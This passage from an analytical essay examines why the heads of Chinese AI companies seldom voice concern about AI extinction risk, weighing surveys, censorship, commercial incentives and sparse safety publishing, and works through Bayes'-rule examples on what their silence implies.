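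Most Chinese company heads may not be worried. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. But this question is about the overall balance, so even Amodei, who gives a 75% chance of a very good future, could probably answer yes.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* asked more directly about extinction. In April 2024, it polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. In an American poll with a similar question, 44% of adults thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

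The difference may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, but so did American adults who answered a nearly identical question. When the students chose the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk came second, behind surveillance. The survey was anonymous, but respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, so some may have been careful about what they said.

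If the eight Chinese company heads were like these students, we would expect one or two of them to think AI could threaten humanity. One of them has signed two warnings, which fits that expectation quite well. Company heads may think differently from students, though Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua and its founders have much the same background as the students.

Western readers tend to think first of official limits on speech as the explanation for the silence. The New York Times suggested that officials "may also be silencing" pessimists, but its examples involve present-day harms that could embarrass a particular industry or the government, not human extinction. It reported that posts about self-driving car crashes had been censored and that state media had compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement.

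State media have themselves printed warnings about superintelligence. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts from an interview with Zeng by a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Zeng asked what would happen if superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent". He thought it better "to slow down a bit" than to risk leading society into "an irreversible and perilous situation". The editor's note mentioned that AI pioneers had supported a call to prohibit superintelligence, and did not criticise the call. Zeng does not explicitly endorse a ban in the excerpts, and China Daily added that his views were not necessarily its own. Still, the government would hardly have let the excerpts appear under the headline "Better slow than sorry" if it had banned the subject.

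Chinese experts also criticise the government's rush into AI more generally. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC elites voice AI skepticism* cites an economist at Peking University who complained that some local governments now regard traditional industries as outdated. It also reports that the Party leadership is increasingly taking such concerns into account. These complaints concern wasted investment rather than extinction, but they show that experts can question the policy in public.

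A weaker version of the censorship explanation is more plausible. The authorities may tolerate the subject but not every speaker. Zeng is an academic with several official posts, while DeepSeek reportedly had orders not to talk to the press without approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between the competing aims of control and growth. An entrepreneur could seem unhelpful by warning of catastrophe when the leadership wants growth, or reckless by playing down the danger when it wants control. Silence is safe in both periods, so an entrepreneur might choose it without being ordered to.

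Chinese lab leaders also have a commercial reason to stay silent. Their companies compete largely with cheap models that anyone can download, and tighter safety rules could make such models harder to release. American labs may have the opposite incentive. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American labs are warning of danger just as cheap Chinese models erode their commercial edge. Self-interest could therefore lead an American lab leader to talk about extinction and a Chinese lab leader to avoid the subject, even if both thought extinction equally likely.

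A related explanation, from The New York Times, is that Chinese technology companies concentrate on practical uses of AI while many leading American companies pursue AGI. This may well be true of companies that mainly sell apps and advertising, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek, whose head puts AGI ahead of profit, or Alibaba, whose head has announced he is aiming for superintelligence.

Chinese companies also publish little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarised the research firm SemiAnalysis's count of 857 models that the eight Chinese companies in this comparison and StepFun released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately. A company head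 who doesn't publish routine test results is unlikely to volunteer his views on extinction risk, whatever they are. The summary gives no American figure, so it can't show how much less the Chinese companies publish than American ones.

This habit may be changing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argued in December that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. If company heads start to talk about catastrophe once customers or regulators expect it, their earlier silence will seem to have reflected commercial interests more than their actual beliefs.

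Chinese lab heads may also have said nothing because nobody asked them. This would be the easiest explanation to test, since a single interviewer could ask all eight. Ignorance of the debate is a much less likely reason for their silence, because TechNode, which reports on the Chinese technology industry, covered the extinction statement the day after its release in *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).

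Finally, researchers may have missed existing remarks, partly because keyword searches are biased. A search for 生存风险 finds people who use the extinction debate's vocabulary, but would miss someone who said in everyday language that machines might one day get rid of us.

Researchers are less likely to have missed a plain, public warning of extinction from one of the eight than a vague remark or a dismissal, because a warning is more newsworthy. The Future of Life Institute publicised Zhang's signature and would surely do the same for Robin Li's or Pony Ma's.

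These explanations are compatible, and they may not apply equally to every lab head. A general ban on the subject is the least convincing explanation. Commercial caution and the lack of questions probably explain much of the silence, and a real difference in belief may well explain some of the rest.

### How much silence should change an estimate

Silence is evidence of a lack of worry only if worried people would usually speak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. The inputs below are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often worried company heads keep quiet.

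Imagine 200 company heads, of whom 100 are privately worried about extinction and 100 are not. Before we know whether one of them has spoken, we would put the chance that he is worried at 50%. Suppose that worried heads stay silent 30% of the time and unworried heads 95% of the time. Then 30 worried heads and 95 unworried ones are silent, so the chance that a silent head is worried is 30/125, or 24%, about half our original estimate.

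Suppose 100 lab heads are worried and 100 are not. If 80% of the worried heads and 98% of the unworried ones stay silent, the silent group consists of 80 worried heads and 98 unworried ones. The chance that a silent head is worried is then 80/178, or 45%, so silence lowers our estimate only slightly from the initial 50%.

The first pair of rates is probably closer to the United States in 2026, where interviewers regularly ask lab heads about extinction and several rivals have already answered. The second is probably closer to China, where a worried lab head gets few questions and has little to gain by speaking up. Silence is therefore better evidence about an American lab head's views than about a Chinese lab head's.

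A warning is strong evidence of worry under both sets of assumptions. In the first case, 70 worried heads and 5 unworried ones warn of extinction, so a head who warns has a 93% chance of being worried. In the second, 20 worried heads and 2 unworried ones warn, so the chance is 91%. Both results assume that unworried heads almost never issue warnings. If Stokel-Walker's concern is justified and, say, 30 of the 100 unworried heads warn of extinction for commercial reasons, while 70 worried heads also warn, the chance falls to 70%.

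The starting estimate matters at least as much as the silence. Someone who started from the student survey's 17% instead of 50% would end up at 6% with the first pair of rates and 14% with the second. Both are well below the 45% that someone who started from 50% would reach after the same silence. Two people who agree about everything on the record can therefore still disagree about what Chinese company heads think, because they started from different estimates.

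The calculation applies only to heads who have been silent. Zhang has signed two warnings, Yang Zhilin has mentioned a threat to humanity as a hypothetical, and Robin Li has joked that AI isn't improving fast enough. Li's joke is better evidence of a lack of worry than silence would be. That leaves Liang Wenfeng, Eddie Wu, Yan Junjie, Pony Ma and Liang Rubo. Starting from 50%, we would expect about one of these five to be privately worried at the first pair of rates and about two at the second. Starting from the student figure, we would expect fewer than one in either case.
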